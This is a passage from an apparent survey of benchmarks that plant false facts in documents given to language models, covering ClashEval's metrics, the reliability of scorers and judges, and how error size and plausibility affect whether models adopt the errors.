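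The researchers also tested the models on writing tasks built from all 86 questions. For example, a user might ask the model to use an attached document to expand personal study notes on chest injuries or update an emergency department's protocol. These requests have no answer letter to score, so the judge recorded whether the model did the task, whether it flagged the conflict, and whether it corrected the false claim. It also recorded whether a reader could tell the document's claims from the model's own. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and had the highest correction rate. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it did comply.

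Even refusals were hard to label. Luo and colleagues read 74 of them and found that only nine were complete, with no output. Many proposed alternatives, and some corrected the main error and drafted a revised version of the text, which a user would probably consider helpful.

The share of flagged conflicts also depended heavily on how plausible the planted errors were. The five models rated the plausibility of each false document, from impossible to already established. Nearly all responses flagged the conflict when the document was rated impossible, but only about a quarter did for the most plausible documents. A benchmark full of absurd errors would therefore produce a high detection rate that would not show how well models detect the errors readers are likely to miss.

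### False alarms and vague warnings

Like adoption rates, detection rates mean little without a matching test on true documents. A model that added RGB's fixed sentence to every response would get a perfect score on the altered documents. Amamou and colleagues ran one set-up in which GPT-4o mini reported errors in 100% of its responses but answered only about 35% of the questions correctly. The model may have recognised every altered document, or the prompt may have led it to report errors whether or not it found any. We can't tell which from the detection rate without true documents for comparison.

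Pham and Tran measured false alarms. Their method makes a model state what the passage claims, what the model itself knows, and whether the two conflict. On the GRACE question set, a Qwen model flagged a conflict on 12.7% of the items with a correct passage, and a Llama model on 14.2%. Qwen also flagged a conflict on 49.7% of its remaining wrong answers, and Llama on 38.3%. Pham and Tran call the unflagged wrong answers unwarned.

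A model can flag a wrong passage without giving the reader the right answer. When the models flagged one type of wrong passage, the part of the response stating their own knowledge contained the right answer 63.6% of the time for Qwen and 43.8% for Llama. Pham and Tran ran no user study, so they did not measure how many people would read the warning or act on it.

Some warnings are so muddled that two careful people could give them different yes-or-no labels. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to false statements by users and found that corrections often mix agreement with disagreement, which hides the correction from the reader. Luo and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by counting a flag only if the response described a tension with the document's central claim. They didn't count doubts about a minor detail or a mere mention that the information came from a document.

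RGB's fixed sentence was supposed to avoid this problem, but models didn't use it consistently. In a separate RGB test, with documents that lacked the answer, ChatGPT gave the prescribed refusal in 24.67% of its English responses, while the ChatGPT judge counted 45% as refusals. On the altered English documents, eight responses contained the fixed sentence but the judge counted only seven detections, so it did not count at least one response that contained the required sentence.

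### When string matching counts a denial as a correct answer

The simplest automatic scorer searches the response for the correct answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) points out that this search can miss correct answers that are written in another form ("3" instead of "three"), use synonyms or paraphrases, or give a different level of detail. In planted-error tests, the search can also overrate a model by counting a response as correct when it mentions the right answer only to deny it.

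One of Fasolino's passages moved the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. If a model answers "Madrid, not Paris", a scorer that only searches for the keyword "Paris" will mark the response correct, even though the model has adopted the error. Such a scorer will also tend to make models seem more resistant to inserted negations than to swapped names, because changing "Barack Obama was the 44th President" to "was never the 44th President" leaves all the keywords in place, whereas swapping a name removes one.

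Fasolino's revised scorer first checks whether the response abstains, then reads the answer to any yes-or-no question, and otherwise accepts the keyword only if no negating word applies to it. A separate check for adoption searches for the values that the edits introduced. That check could mistake a correction for adoption if the response repeats the planted value, as in "The passage places the tower in Madrid, but it is in Paris". This didn't happen in Fasolino's experiment, where the scorer marked no adopting response as correct. The problem would matter more for a model that often quotes errors to correct them.

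Recording the edits also revealed that in 418 of the 1,323 runs that were supposed to include an altered passage, the program found nothing to change, for instance because a passage contained no number to swap. The 139 responses with a planted value are 10.5% of all 1,323 runs but 15.4% of the 905 runs with an altered passage. An earlier version of the study had a worse fault, a rounding rule that altered at least one passage even in the supposedly clean baseline. Fasolino corrected this and withdrew several earlier conclusions, including a ranking of the three types of edit.

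Fasolino acknowledges that the revised scorer still has no human check. The scorer found adoption in only 1.1% of runs with inserted negations, compared with 15.2% each for swapped names and swapped numbers. But it recognises adopted negations only by explicit cues, so the 1.1% is a lower bound.

### Judges that know the right answer

A model judge can follow negation and paraphrase, but its scores may not agree with those from a simple string search. Every response that corrects an error should also count as accurate, yet Amamou and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o mini imply 77 corrected responses and only 71 accurate ones. The mismatch was much larger when they converted the documents into a knowledge graph, a network of entities and their relations, and GPT-3.5 combined it with its own knowledge. The published percentages for that test fit 90 corrected responses out of 99, but only 24 accurate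 ones. Either the judge credited dozens of corrections the models never made, or the string search missed dozens of right answers.

Planted errors are particularly hard for judge models to score because the models have often learned the correct answer. To count an adoption, a judge has to confirm that a response matches a false answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on this kind of comparison by replacing a question's reference answer with a wrong one and telling the judge to grade responses against it. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% with randomly chosen wrong ones, about the same as the 50% it would have scored by rejecting every response.

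Judging accuracy fell most when the response matched the false reference. A planted-error benchmark needs its judge to recognise this match, because a judge that misses it would undercount adoptions and make the tested model look more robust. Plausible false references reduced accuracy less, and GPT-4o scored 77.1% on them. A firmer instruction to follow the reference narrowed the accuracy gap between original and random references from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened it to 66.2.

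Lee and colleagues concluded that greater capability doesn't remove the problem, since larger models in the same family were often no better. Their results for reasoning models are more encouraging. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.3% with the random SciQ references, and by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

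*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge when its judgments differed from those of human annotators. The paper suggests that newer models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2's performance on a task requiring its own knowledge dropped most sharply when the context contradicted that knowledge. This evidence about judging is indirect, and Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 suggests the opposite.

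The choice of judge can determine whether an experiment appears to find an effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to turn short factual records into sentences. Some records were true, and others contained swapped facts, such as a date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, which took place in 1620. The models were supposed to repeat the false facts, so the judges scored faithfulness to the record from 1 to 5. Lower scores for false records would suggest that the models' own knowledge was interfering.

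With Kimi K3 as the judge, false records lowered the average score by 0.049 points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judging the same texts, the drop was 0.177. On 648 texts that the researchers also scored by hand, Kimi's scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points for true records but only 0.16 for false ones. This 0.19-point difference could account for the entire 0.049-point drop.

DeepSeek was a less reliable judge than its early results suggested. Kochelka and colleagues used it to refine the scoring prompt on 540 hand-scored texts, and 80.9% of its scores were within one point of the human score. After finalizing the prompt, they scored another 108 texts by hand. DeepSeek's agreement with the human scores fell from 0.56 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71.

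## ClashEval and the two ways of trusting the wrong source

A language model can trust the wrong source in two ways. It can give up a right answer because a passage contradicts it, or keep a wrong answer even though the passage contains the right one. Wu and colleagues built ClashEval to measure both faults on one set of questions. The answers are doses, times, years, names and other short facts, so scoring them takes less judgement than scoring the longer responses that model judges struggle with.

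### From web page to question

The researchers collected web pages in six domains and had GPT-4o write questions from the text. For each question, GPT-4o also supplied the answer and the excerpt it had used.

The drug questions come from a random sample of 500 pages on UpToDate, a medical reference website for clinicians. Each answer had to be a number of milligrams, and 249 questions remained after GPT-4o checked them against the criteria. For news, Wu and colleagues took 1,486 Associated Press articles from 15 to 25 March 2024, asked for one question per article with a clear numerical answer, and kept 238 after a similar check. The 191 sports questions come from Wikipedia's tables of Olympic records in nine sports.

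The other three domains share a pool of 1,000 random Wikipedia articles. The researchers dropped any question whose excerpt did not appear word for word in the article, and they accepted only answers that were a four-digit year, a first and last name, or a city without its state. They then drew 200 of the remaining questions for each domain.

| Domain | Questions | Altered passages per question | GPT-4o right without a passage | GPT-4o right with the true passage |
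|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | 10 | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| News | 238 | 10 | 8.8% | 97.1% |
| Years | 200 | 10 | 54.0% | 99.0% |
| Olympic records | 191 | 10 | 62.8% | 92.1% |
| Names | 200 | 3 | 44.5% | 99.0% |
| Places | 200 | 3 | 57.5% | 92.5% |

The question counts in the table add up to 1,278, but Wu and colleagues give the total as 1,294. An earlier version of the paper, *How faithful are RAG models?* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), gives the same total for a slightly different set of questions, whose counts add up to 1,307. The published results are probably based on 1,278 questions, because weighting GPT-4o's accuracy in each domain by the table's counts gives the overall 46.7% that Wu and colleagues report. The difference of 16 questions is too small to change any conclusion.

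Wu and colleagues included the news questions as ones that a model can't answer properly without the article. None of the six models they tested got more than 10.9% right unaided, and GPT-4o got 8.8% (21 of 238). A planted error in a news passage therefore rarely replaces a right answer, so this domain, unlike the others, mostly shows whether a model uses passages at all.

Some questions are also odd because GPT-4o was given the page when it wrote them. One asks which Canadian hamlet has the same name as a Scottish surname, and there are surely several. A model could fail that question because it is ambiguous, not because the model lacks the fact. Given the page, the model would have little reason to keep its earlier guess. Questions like this probably make models look a little more likely to accept corrections than they are.

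GPT-4o was used to help write ClashEval and was also one of the models tested on it. This doesn't seem to have given it much of an advantage, since three other models scored higher.

### A tenfold overdose and a city called Miameme

For doses, news figures and sports records, Wu and colleagues multiplied the true value by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10. The true answer to the olanzapine question is 30 mg, so the altered passages give doses from 3 mg to 300 mg. Some of these could pass for a real maximum dose, while others should look wrong to anyone who knows the drug.

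ClashEval describes shifting years in steps of 20, from 100 years too early to 100 years too late, which also makes ten versions. Its published example uses shifts of 11 and 77 years instead, so either the description or the example is probably left over from a different version. The example concerns the year in which the US congressman Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a House committee. The true year is 1976, and the altered passages have 1899, 1965, 1987 and 2053. The year 2053 is clearly impossible because it is in the future, but only someone who knows roughly when Thompson lived would recognize 1899 as wrong. A shift forward can thus be much easier to catch than an equal shift backward.

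Names and places can't be multiplied, so the researchers prompted a model for three kinds of replacement:

| Original | Slight | Significant | Comical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Green | Rob Greene | Bilgorn Grevalle | Blob Lawnface |
| Miami | Fort Lauderdale | Marisole | Miameme |

The levels don't mean quite the same thing in the two domains. A slight change leaves most of a person's name intact but replaces a city with a different real one. The comical versions can also contain clues to the original. In one example, the correct answer was the tennis player Sandy Gumulya. The model answered Tatiana Poutchek without a passage, but Sandy Gumulya when given a passage with "Sandy Bubbleyumya". As with "Simpsonsopolis" and Simferopol, it rejected the planted error even though it hadn't given the right answer unaided.

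Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert the errors in the drug and news passages, since a fact can take several forms in running text. If every question has its full set of edits, the benchmark contains 8,780 altered passages about numbers and years and only 1,200 about names and places, so an overall result mostly reflects how models handle numbers and years.

*ClashEval Supplemental Material* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) lists the fields in each record of the public dataset: the question, the original and altered passages, the original and altered answers, the domain, and the degree of the change. All of the data is in English. Because each record includes the altered answer, researchers can count how often a model adopts it instead of guessing from a fall in accuracy. The listed fields don't include any model's prior answers, so a researcher who tests a new model has to run the closed-book probe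 first.

### Three measures

ClashEval includes the original passages so that a method can't earn a perfect score by ignoring every passage, but such a method can still score well if the altered passages greatly outnumber the originals. The copy of the dataset that Pham and Tran used had 1,247 original passages and 9,695 altered ones. When they scored all the records together, the best total with Llama-3.1-8B came from a method that never reads the passage.

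Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring different kinds of trial separately. Let P stand for a right prior answer, C for a right passage, and A for a right answer with the passage in the prompt. With Pr for probability and the tall bar for "given that", their measures are:

Accuracy = Pr(A | P or C)

Context bias = Pr(not A | P and not C)

Prior bias = Pr(not A | C and not P)

All three measures exclude trials in which both sources are wrong. This improves on the earlier version of the paper, where the main measure was the share of all responses that agreed with the passage. GPT-4, the main model in that version, had a correct prior answer only about 35% of the time, so most agreement with a wrong passage would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

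The six models got the following results in 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the figures are a historical record.

| Model | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 74.3% | 15.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 65.8% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62.4% | 24.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% | 31.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3 | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |

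Wu and colleagues call Claude Opus the top performer on all three measures. It clearly leads on two of them but ties with GPT-4o and Llama-3 on prior bias.

### Why GPT-4o's 60.8% became 30.4%

GPT-4o gave up its right answers about six times in ten, though its context bias of 30.4% could be misread as about three in ten. Wu and colleagues also published each model's rates for the two kinds of conflict, and these are the rates to compare with adoption rates from other benchmarks.

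When the prior answer was right and the passage was wrong:

| Model | Kept the right prior answer | Adopted the wrong passage | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

When the prior answer was wrong and the passage was right:

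| Model | Kept the wrong prior answer | Followed the right passage | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 90.1% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 88.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4% | 86.0% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 90.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 84.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3 | 4.1% | 79.3% | 16.6% |

Every listed bias is half of the corresponding rate here, apart from rounding. GPT-4o's 60.8% becomes a context bias of 30.4%, and its 4.1% becomes a prior bias of 2.1%. Its accuracy is the mean of its success rates in the two kinds of conflict:

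(0.327 + 0.903) / 2 = 0.615.

The same arithmetic reproduces the accuracy of the other five models.

In 100 trials of each kind, or 200 in all, GPT-4o would keep its right answer in 32.7 and follow the right passage in 90.3, so it would be right in 123 (61.5%). It would adopt a wrong passage in 60.8 trials (30.4%), keep a wrong prior answer in 4.1 (2.1%), and give some other answer in the remaining 12.1 (6.1%).

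The listed figures are therefore consistent with each other. They are shares of all the trials in which exactly one source was right, with the two kinds of trial weighted equally. They don't match the definitions, because context bias is defined as a share of only the trials with a right prior answer and a wrong passage. A model that copied every wrong passage would have a context bias of 100% under that definition, but 50% on the listed scale.

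The equal weighting must have been a choice, because the dataset has far more trials of one kind than the other. GPT-4o answered about 597 questions correctly without a passage, and the altered passages for those questions would give roughly 4,500 trials with a right prior answer and a wrong passage. The 681 or so questions it got wrong would give only one trial each with a correct passage. If every trial counted the same, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 40% instead of 61.5%.

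Wu and colleagues may have sampled the wrong-passage trials to match the number of right-passage ones. Their 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 60.8% rate runs from 57.1% to 64.3%, which is about the width expected from 700 trials and much wider than expected from 4,500. The same rate was 58.2% in the one-passage baseline for a separate test of five-passage prompts, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that they really differ.

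The ClashEval abstract says that models override their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time". This is the rate before halving, and only two of the six models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, exceed 60%. The mean across all six is about 49%, but the rates vary widely, with GPT-3.5's twice that of Claude Opus.

### Fewer planted errors, lower accuracy

Llama-3 adopted fewer planted errors than GPT-4o (52.9% against 60.8%), but its accuracy was 11.5 points lower because more of its answers matched neither its prior answer nor the passage. When the prior answer was right and the passage was wrong, 26.3% of Llama-3's responses matched neither source, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o, so Llama-3 abandoned the right answer more often overall. It also gave more of these "neither" answers than GPT-4o when the passage was right.

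The Thompson example shows what such an answer can look like. The model's prior answer was 1975, the altered passage had 1987, and the model answered 1977. (That trial doesn't count towards the three measures, because 1975 was wrong too.)

Much of Llama-3's trouble seems to have been with numbers. Given the true passage, it answered only 59.8% of the drug questions and 52.4% of the Olympic records questions correctly, compared with 86.3% and 92.1% for GPT-4o. Llama-3 scored above 90% in each of the other four domains. It may have misread the tables of records, written times in a form that the scoring rejected, or declined to answer some medical questions. The published rates don't separate these possibilities. In each case, Llama-3 could avoid being counted as adopting a planted error without having detected it, so its lower adoption rate wouldn't be a sign of good judgement.

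The three measures treat these answers inconsistently. The formula for context bias counts every wrong answer, whatever its source, which would give Llama-3 a rate of 79.2%, the worst of the six models, and GPT-4o a rate of 67.3%. But Wu and colleagues also describe context bias as the probability that the model "uses the context while the prior is correct", which covers only answers adopted from the context. Apart from the halving, their listed figures match this description, which is why Llama-3 looks better than GPT-4o on context bias and worse on accuracy.

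Claude Opus and GPT-4o make a cleaner comparison, because they knew about equally much. Claude Opus answered 46.3% of the questions correctly without a passage and 93.9% with the correct one, against 46.7% and 94.1% for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in the passage almost twice as often as Claude Opus. In June 2024, GPT-4o was also the leading model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. I think this pair is the best argument for running planted-error tests, because the difference would not have shown up in a test of general knowledge on these questions or a RAG test with only correct passages.

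### The passage usually won

All six models followed wrong passages far more often than they kept wrong prior answers. For GPT-4o, the rates were 60.8% and 4.1%. The ratio was smallest for Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 49.0% to 7.4%.

Comparing these rates is less informative than it looks, because one covers questions the model had answered correctly and the other covers questions it had got wrong. Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, which makes those answers easier to displace. The standard instruction also told the models to use the passage, without warning that it might be false.

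Claude Opus followed 90.1% of the correct passages and only 31.3% of the wrong ones, a gap of almost 59 points. For GPT-3.5 the gap was under 22 points. Some of the gap probably reflects a model's ability to tell good passages from bad, but a model that never examined the passage and followed it whenever it was unsure of its own answer would also show a gap.

In ClashEval, GPT-3.5 tended to follow the retrieved passage whether it was right or wrong. It followed 84.1% of the right passages and 62.6% of the wrong ones, whereas choosing at random would have meant following about half of each. Wu and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 as close to random at choosing between the two sources. Both models' accuracy was near 50%, but a model that copied every passage would also score about 50%.

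The researchers also took only one response per question in the closed-book probe, so lucky guesses probably raise the adoption rates somewhat.

### One fact at a time, with too many errors

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions, which ask for single facts, don't require multi-step reasoning or combining documents, and that RAG systems are used in many domains beyond these six. Summarizing a drug's risks, for instance, gives a model more chances to notice a wrong dose, but also more chances to repeat it without noticing.

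The errors are also artificial. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers wrote that they had relied on their own sense of which values were reasonable, and that natural errors would more often be typos, ambiguities or missing information. A typo might well turn 30 mg into 300 mg, so the tenfold edits are plausible. Missing information is harder to imitate by changing one value, and ClashEval doesn't include it.

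Wrong passages are also much more common in ClashEval than the researchers would expect in normal use, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how often deployed systems go wrong. The accuracy measure also gives wrong passages more weight than they would have in normal use, because it counts trials with right and wrong passages equally. For a search system whose pages are nearly always right, the rate of following right passages would matter most, and GPT-4o (90.3%) and Claude Opus (90.1%) were nearly equal on that rate.

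## How the size of the error affects adoption

ClashEval's adoption rates average over errors of very different sizes, so a passage that raises a 30 mg dose to 36 mg counts as much as one that raises it to 300 mg. Each question comes with several altered passages, so Wu and colleagues could also plot how often models followed a passage against how far its value was from the original. Models followed the passage less often as the distance grew. Large errors are still not reliably safe, because whether a model detects one depends on its knowledge of the subject and on the prompt's instructions.

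### How ClashEval measures distance

For doses, news figures and sports records, the distance is the absolute logarithm of a ratio. If the passage gives a value v and the comparison value is v₀, then

d = |log(v / v₀)|.

With base-10 logarithms, a tenfold error in either direction has a distance of 1, so 3 mg and 300 mg are equally far from 30 mg. Subtraction would put 300 mg ten times as far away as 3 mg. For dates, the distance is the number of years between them, because a ratio would make 1899 and 1976 look almost identical.

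Changes to names and places can't be measured numerically, so the plots show the slight, significant and comical versions in that order. Wu and colleagues code these levels as 1, 2 and 3 in the public dataset. The codes indicate only order, so the step from Fort Lauderdale to the invented Marisole isn't necessarily the same size as the step from Marisole to Miameme.

The researchers then fitted a straight line:

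share following the passage ≈ a + b·d.

The intercept, a, is the estimated share of passages the model follows as the error approaches zero. The slope, b, is the change in that share for each extra unit of distance. If a is 80% and b is −40 percentage points, the line predicts that the model will follow 73% of passages with a 1.5-fold error and 40% of those with a tenfold error.

Models that did better on ClashEval overall adopted wrong passages less often when the error was small (a lower intercept), and their adoption rate fell faster as the error grew (a steeper downward slope). Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus followed wrong passages 30% less than GPT-4o for errors of the same size. They probably mean percentage points, since the two models' overall adoption rates, 31.3% and 60.8%, differ by 29.5 points.

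Domains are harder to compare than models. A slope per year and a slope per tenfold change have different units, so their steepness can't be meaningfully compared. The curves in the paper's first version also include trials in which the prior answer was wrong, as it was in most of the news trials.

### One dose accepted, three rejected

The olanzapine question shows how much adoption depends on the model's prior answer. Wu and colleagues first published it in the early version of their paper, which mainly tested GPT-4, so the answers come from that model, not GPT-4o. GPT-4's prior answer was 20 mg, and the true maximum was 30 mg.

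| Dose in the passage | Ratio to the true dose | Ratio to the prior answer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 10-fold | 6.7-fold | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (true) | none | 1.5-fold | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10-fold | 15-fold | 20 mg |

GPT-4 accepted a dose that was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and rejected every dose that was wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more. Distance from the model's own prior answer of 20 mg does not explain these choices, because it rejected 12 mg but accepted 45 mg, which is further from 20 mg.

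Wu and colleagues are inconsistent about which distance they plot. Their text describes the distance from the prior answer, but a figure caption describes the distance from the reference value. The two can differ only when the prior answer is wrong. In that case, only the distance from the prior answer could influence the model, because the model has no access to the reference value.

The drug's label may explain the odd result at 12 mg. American Regent's label for olanzapine injection (2020) gives three doses of 10 mg as an example of maximal injected dosing, and allows patients who then switch to tablets to start on 5 to 20 mg a day. GPT-4's 20 mg matches the top of the oral range, and the benchmark's 30 mg matches the injected maximum. A maximum of 12 mg would rule out ordinary doses such as 15 or 20 mg, which a model has probably seen many times in training. A maximum of 45 mg is too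 high, but it doesn't contradict those doses.

### A record ten times too slow

GPT-4 also answered the example labelled as speed skating. It knew this Olympic record, so the two ways of measuring distance give the same result. It rejected 4.904 seconds, about a tenth of the true 49.45 seconds, but accepted 8:10.450, about ten times the true value, even though both errors are the same distance from the truth on the plot. The model also accepted 19.618 seconds, a 2.5-fold error of the kind it had rejected for olanzapine.

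If the question was about the 100 metres butterfly, as seems likely, both accepted times are absurd. A swimmer would have to go two and a half times as fast as the record-holder to finish in 19.618 seconds, while a casual swimmer could beat 8:10. If GPT-4 received the printed question about skating 10,000 metres, 8:10 was the most believable time it was offered, since the real record is about twelve and a half minutes. Under either reading, numerical distance does not explain why the model accepted one tenfold error and rejected the other.

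The direction of the error also affects adoption when the answer is a year. In the example about Frank Thompson Jr., GPT-4 accepted 1965 but not 1987, although both are 11 years from the true date. Thompson sat in Congress from 1955 to 1980, so he could have become a committee chairman in 1965 but not in 1987.

These are single responses chosen for a figure, so they don't establish how common such cases are. They do suggest that numerical distance is only a stand-in for plausibility, which depends on what else the model has learned. Some errors have no numerical distance to measure, as when Longpre and colleagues altered a passage to place the number 42 at the gates of heaven.

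### What a straight line can hide

A model that switches abruptly from accepting to rejecting passages as the error grows can produce the same downward slope as one that gradually becomes more cautious. For example, a model that follows every passage with an error of up to twofold and rejects anything larger would accept four of ClashEval's ten multipliers (0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 2) and reject the other six.

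The best-fitting straight line through those ten results predicts 64% adoption for a twofold error, but the real rate is 100%. It predicts 52% for a 2.5-fold error, where the real rate is zero, and an impossible −22% for a tenfold error. Someone who relied on the line would underestimate the risk just below the threshold and overestimate it just above.

Averaging over questions can hide thresholds, even when a line fits the averages well. If a model rejects errors above twofold for one drug, fivefold for another and twentyfold for an obscure statistic, its average adoption rate declines smoothly while its response to each question switches abruptly. The first version of the ClashEval paper suggests that this happens. Wu and colleagues describe "tipping points" at which models return to their prior answers, and found that these varied across models and domains. The slope of the fitted line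 may then mostly reflect how widely the tipping points are spread, which is little help in predicting how a model will respond to a particular passage.

### Small errors that matter

Even if models rejected every large error, they would still adopt the smaller errors that people are most likely to miss. GPT-4 rejected a 300 mg dose of olanzapine, which a pharmacist would almost certainly question, but adopted a 45 mg dose, which a pharmacist might not question.

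A dose of 45 mg could harm patients. The American Regent label warns that three 10 mg injections, 30 mg in total, may cause a significant drop in blood pressure on standing in a substantial number of patients. It recommends checking patients for this before any further injection. A maximum of 45 mg would allow 50% more than those three injections.

Large errors can cause more total harm than small ones even if models adopt them less often. Suppose a model adopts 80% of 1.5-fold errors and 40% of tenfold errors, and its sources contain equal numbers of each. The tenfold errors would cause more total harm if each adopted one did more than twice as much damage as an adopted 1.5-fold error. ClashEval measures how often models adopt errors but not the resulting harm, so its curves can't be used to rank errors by danger.

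### Plausible and implausible contradictions

*Task Matters* tests plausibility directly instead of using numerical distance. The researchers took questions with competing answers from two existing datasets and asked each model whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for the small open model OLMo2-7B.

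Each model then saw one of three main kinds of passage. The first agreed with the model's prior answer. The second, a plausible contradiction, supported the competing answer from the dataset. The third, an implausible contradiction, was a passage that GPT-4o had rewritten to break common sense or logic. In one example, the two plausible passages date the Whitehead torpedo's entry into US Navy service to 1892 and 1894, while the implausible one says that the navy began using it in 1752, after buying the design from France.

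The researchers combined these passages with five tasks. In the task closest to a planted-error test, they told the model to ignore everything it had been given and choose an answer from its own knowledge. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the prior answer.

| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
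| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |

All six models kept their prior answers more often when the contradiction was implausible. GPT-5.2's score fell by 55.5 points with plausible contradictions and by 17.4 with implausible ones. This supports the general idea behind ClashEval's curves with a newer model than any in ClashEval.

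However, the drop doesn't measure how often models adopt planted errors. The plausible passages support real answers that the datasets accept, so a model that changed its answer may have switched to an equally good one. The questions also had four options, so some wrong choices may have matched neither the prior answer nor the passage.

One check in *Task Matters* covers only questions that a model always got right when the passage agreed with it. The table for this check appears to list running averages by mistake. The OLMo2-7B row is 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, which are the running averages of 100, 0, 0 and 0. For Mistral-7B, the published scores are 63.5% with plausible contradictions and 45.3% with implausible ones. Undoing the averaging changes these to about 27% and 50%, which matches the main result instead of reversing it.

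The passages also differed in more than plausibility, because the researchers told GPT-4o to remove any explanation from the implausible ones. When they added an explanation to the plausible passages, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the own-knowledge task fell from 25.7% to 4.1%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 18.4% to 6.4%. The explanation did not change how far the competing answer was from the prior answer. Some of the gap between plausible and implausible passages may therefore come from how well the passages supported their answers.

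The effect of plausibility also changed with the task. When instructed to answer only from the passage, Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's answer 70.2% of the time for plausible contradictions and 41.6% for implausible ones. Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B gave it more often for implausible contradictions (38.2% and 55.1%) than for plausible ones (28.5% and 48.9%). When the task was to copy the sentence that answered the question, all five open models scored higher on implausible passages than on plausible ones.

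In the remaining two tasks, a good answer had to include both views. One of these tasks supplied an agreeing passage alongside the contradiction, and all six models scored between 1.8 and 13.2 points higher when the contradiction was implausible. Since the score rewarded naming both answers, it doesn't measure which one a model trusted more. The task that asked for the model's own knowledge was the only one in which implausible contradictions consistently made models more likely to keep their prior answer.

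### SIM cards and mustard gas as treatments

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reject absurd evidence, such as evidence that a poison works as a medicine. It used 203 clinical questions from expert reviews. Each question asked whether an outcome, such as the death rate, was higher, lower or the same with a treatment compared with an alternative. Reports of the relevant randomized trials, about two per question on average, supplied the evidence.

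The researchers replaced the treatment with a made-up word, a real medicine that usually treats something else, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas or heroin. They changed only the treatment's name, in both the question and the trial reports. GPT-5 mini wrote the altered reports but refused for three of the toxic items, which left 809 in total.

Nine models answered the questions, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models with between 7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They could also answer "uncertain". Mo and colleagues measured how often a model's answer matched the experts' answer for the real treatment. A high score for mustard gas therefore means that the model treated it as an ordinary drug and based its answer on the trial data.

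Models often answered "uncertain" about the substitutes when they weren't given the trial reports, but with the reports they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatments. The researchers also tried a prompt that told models to question the plausibility of claims and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence looked weak or implausible. Even then, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was as much as 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters reacted about as little to the substitution as the version with 8 billion.

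The models' written reasoning contained few objections. When the trial reports were in the prompt, up to 80% of responses about toxic substances gave no indication that anything was wrong. Some responses partly recognized the problem but explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material that takes up little space. Another calculated the benefit for patients in "the ladder arm" of an HIV trial. One rare response objected that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's findings.

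Mo and colleagues also studied how Qwen2.5-7B represents the word "toaster" as it reads a trial report altered to make a toaster the treatment. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from everyday objects using the model's internal numerical representation of each word. After about six mentions in the report, the classifier consistently labelled "toaster" as a treatment. Inserting "toaster" into random sentences from medical trials did not have this effect, so medical vocabulary alone can't explain it. The test covered only one word in one small model, but it suggests that a consistent document can change how a model represents a familiar object.

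### Why absurdity helped in one test and not in the other

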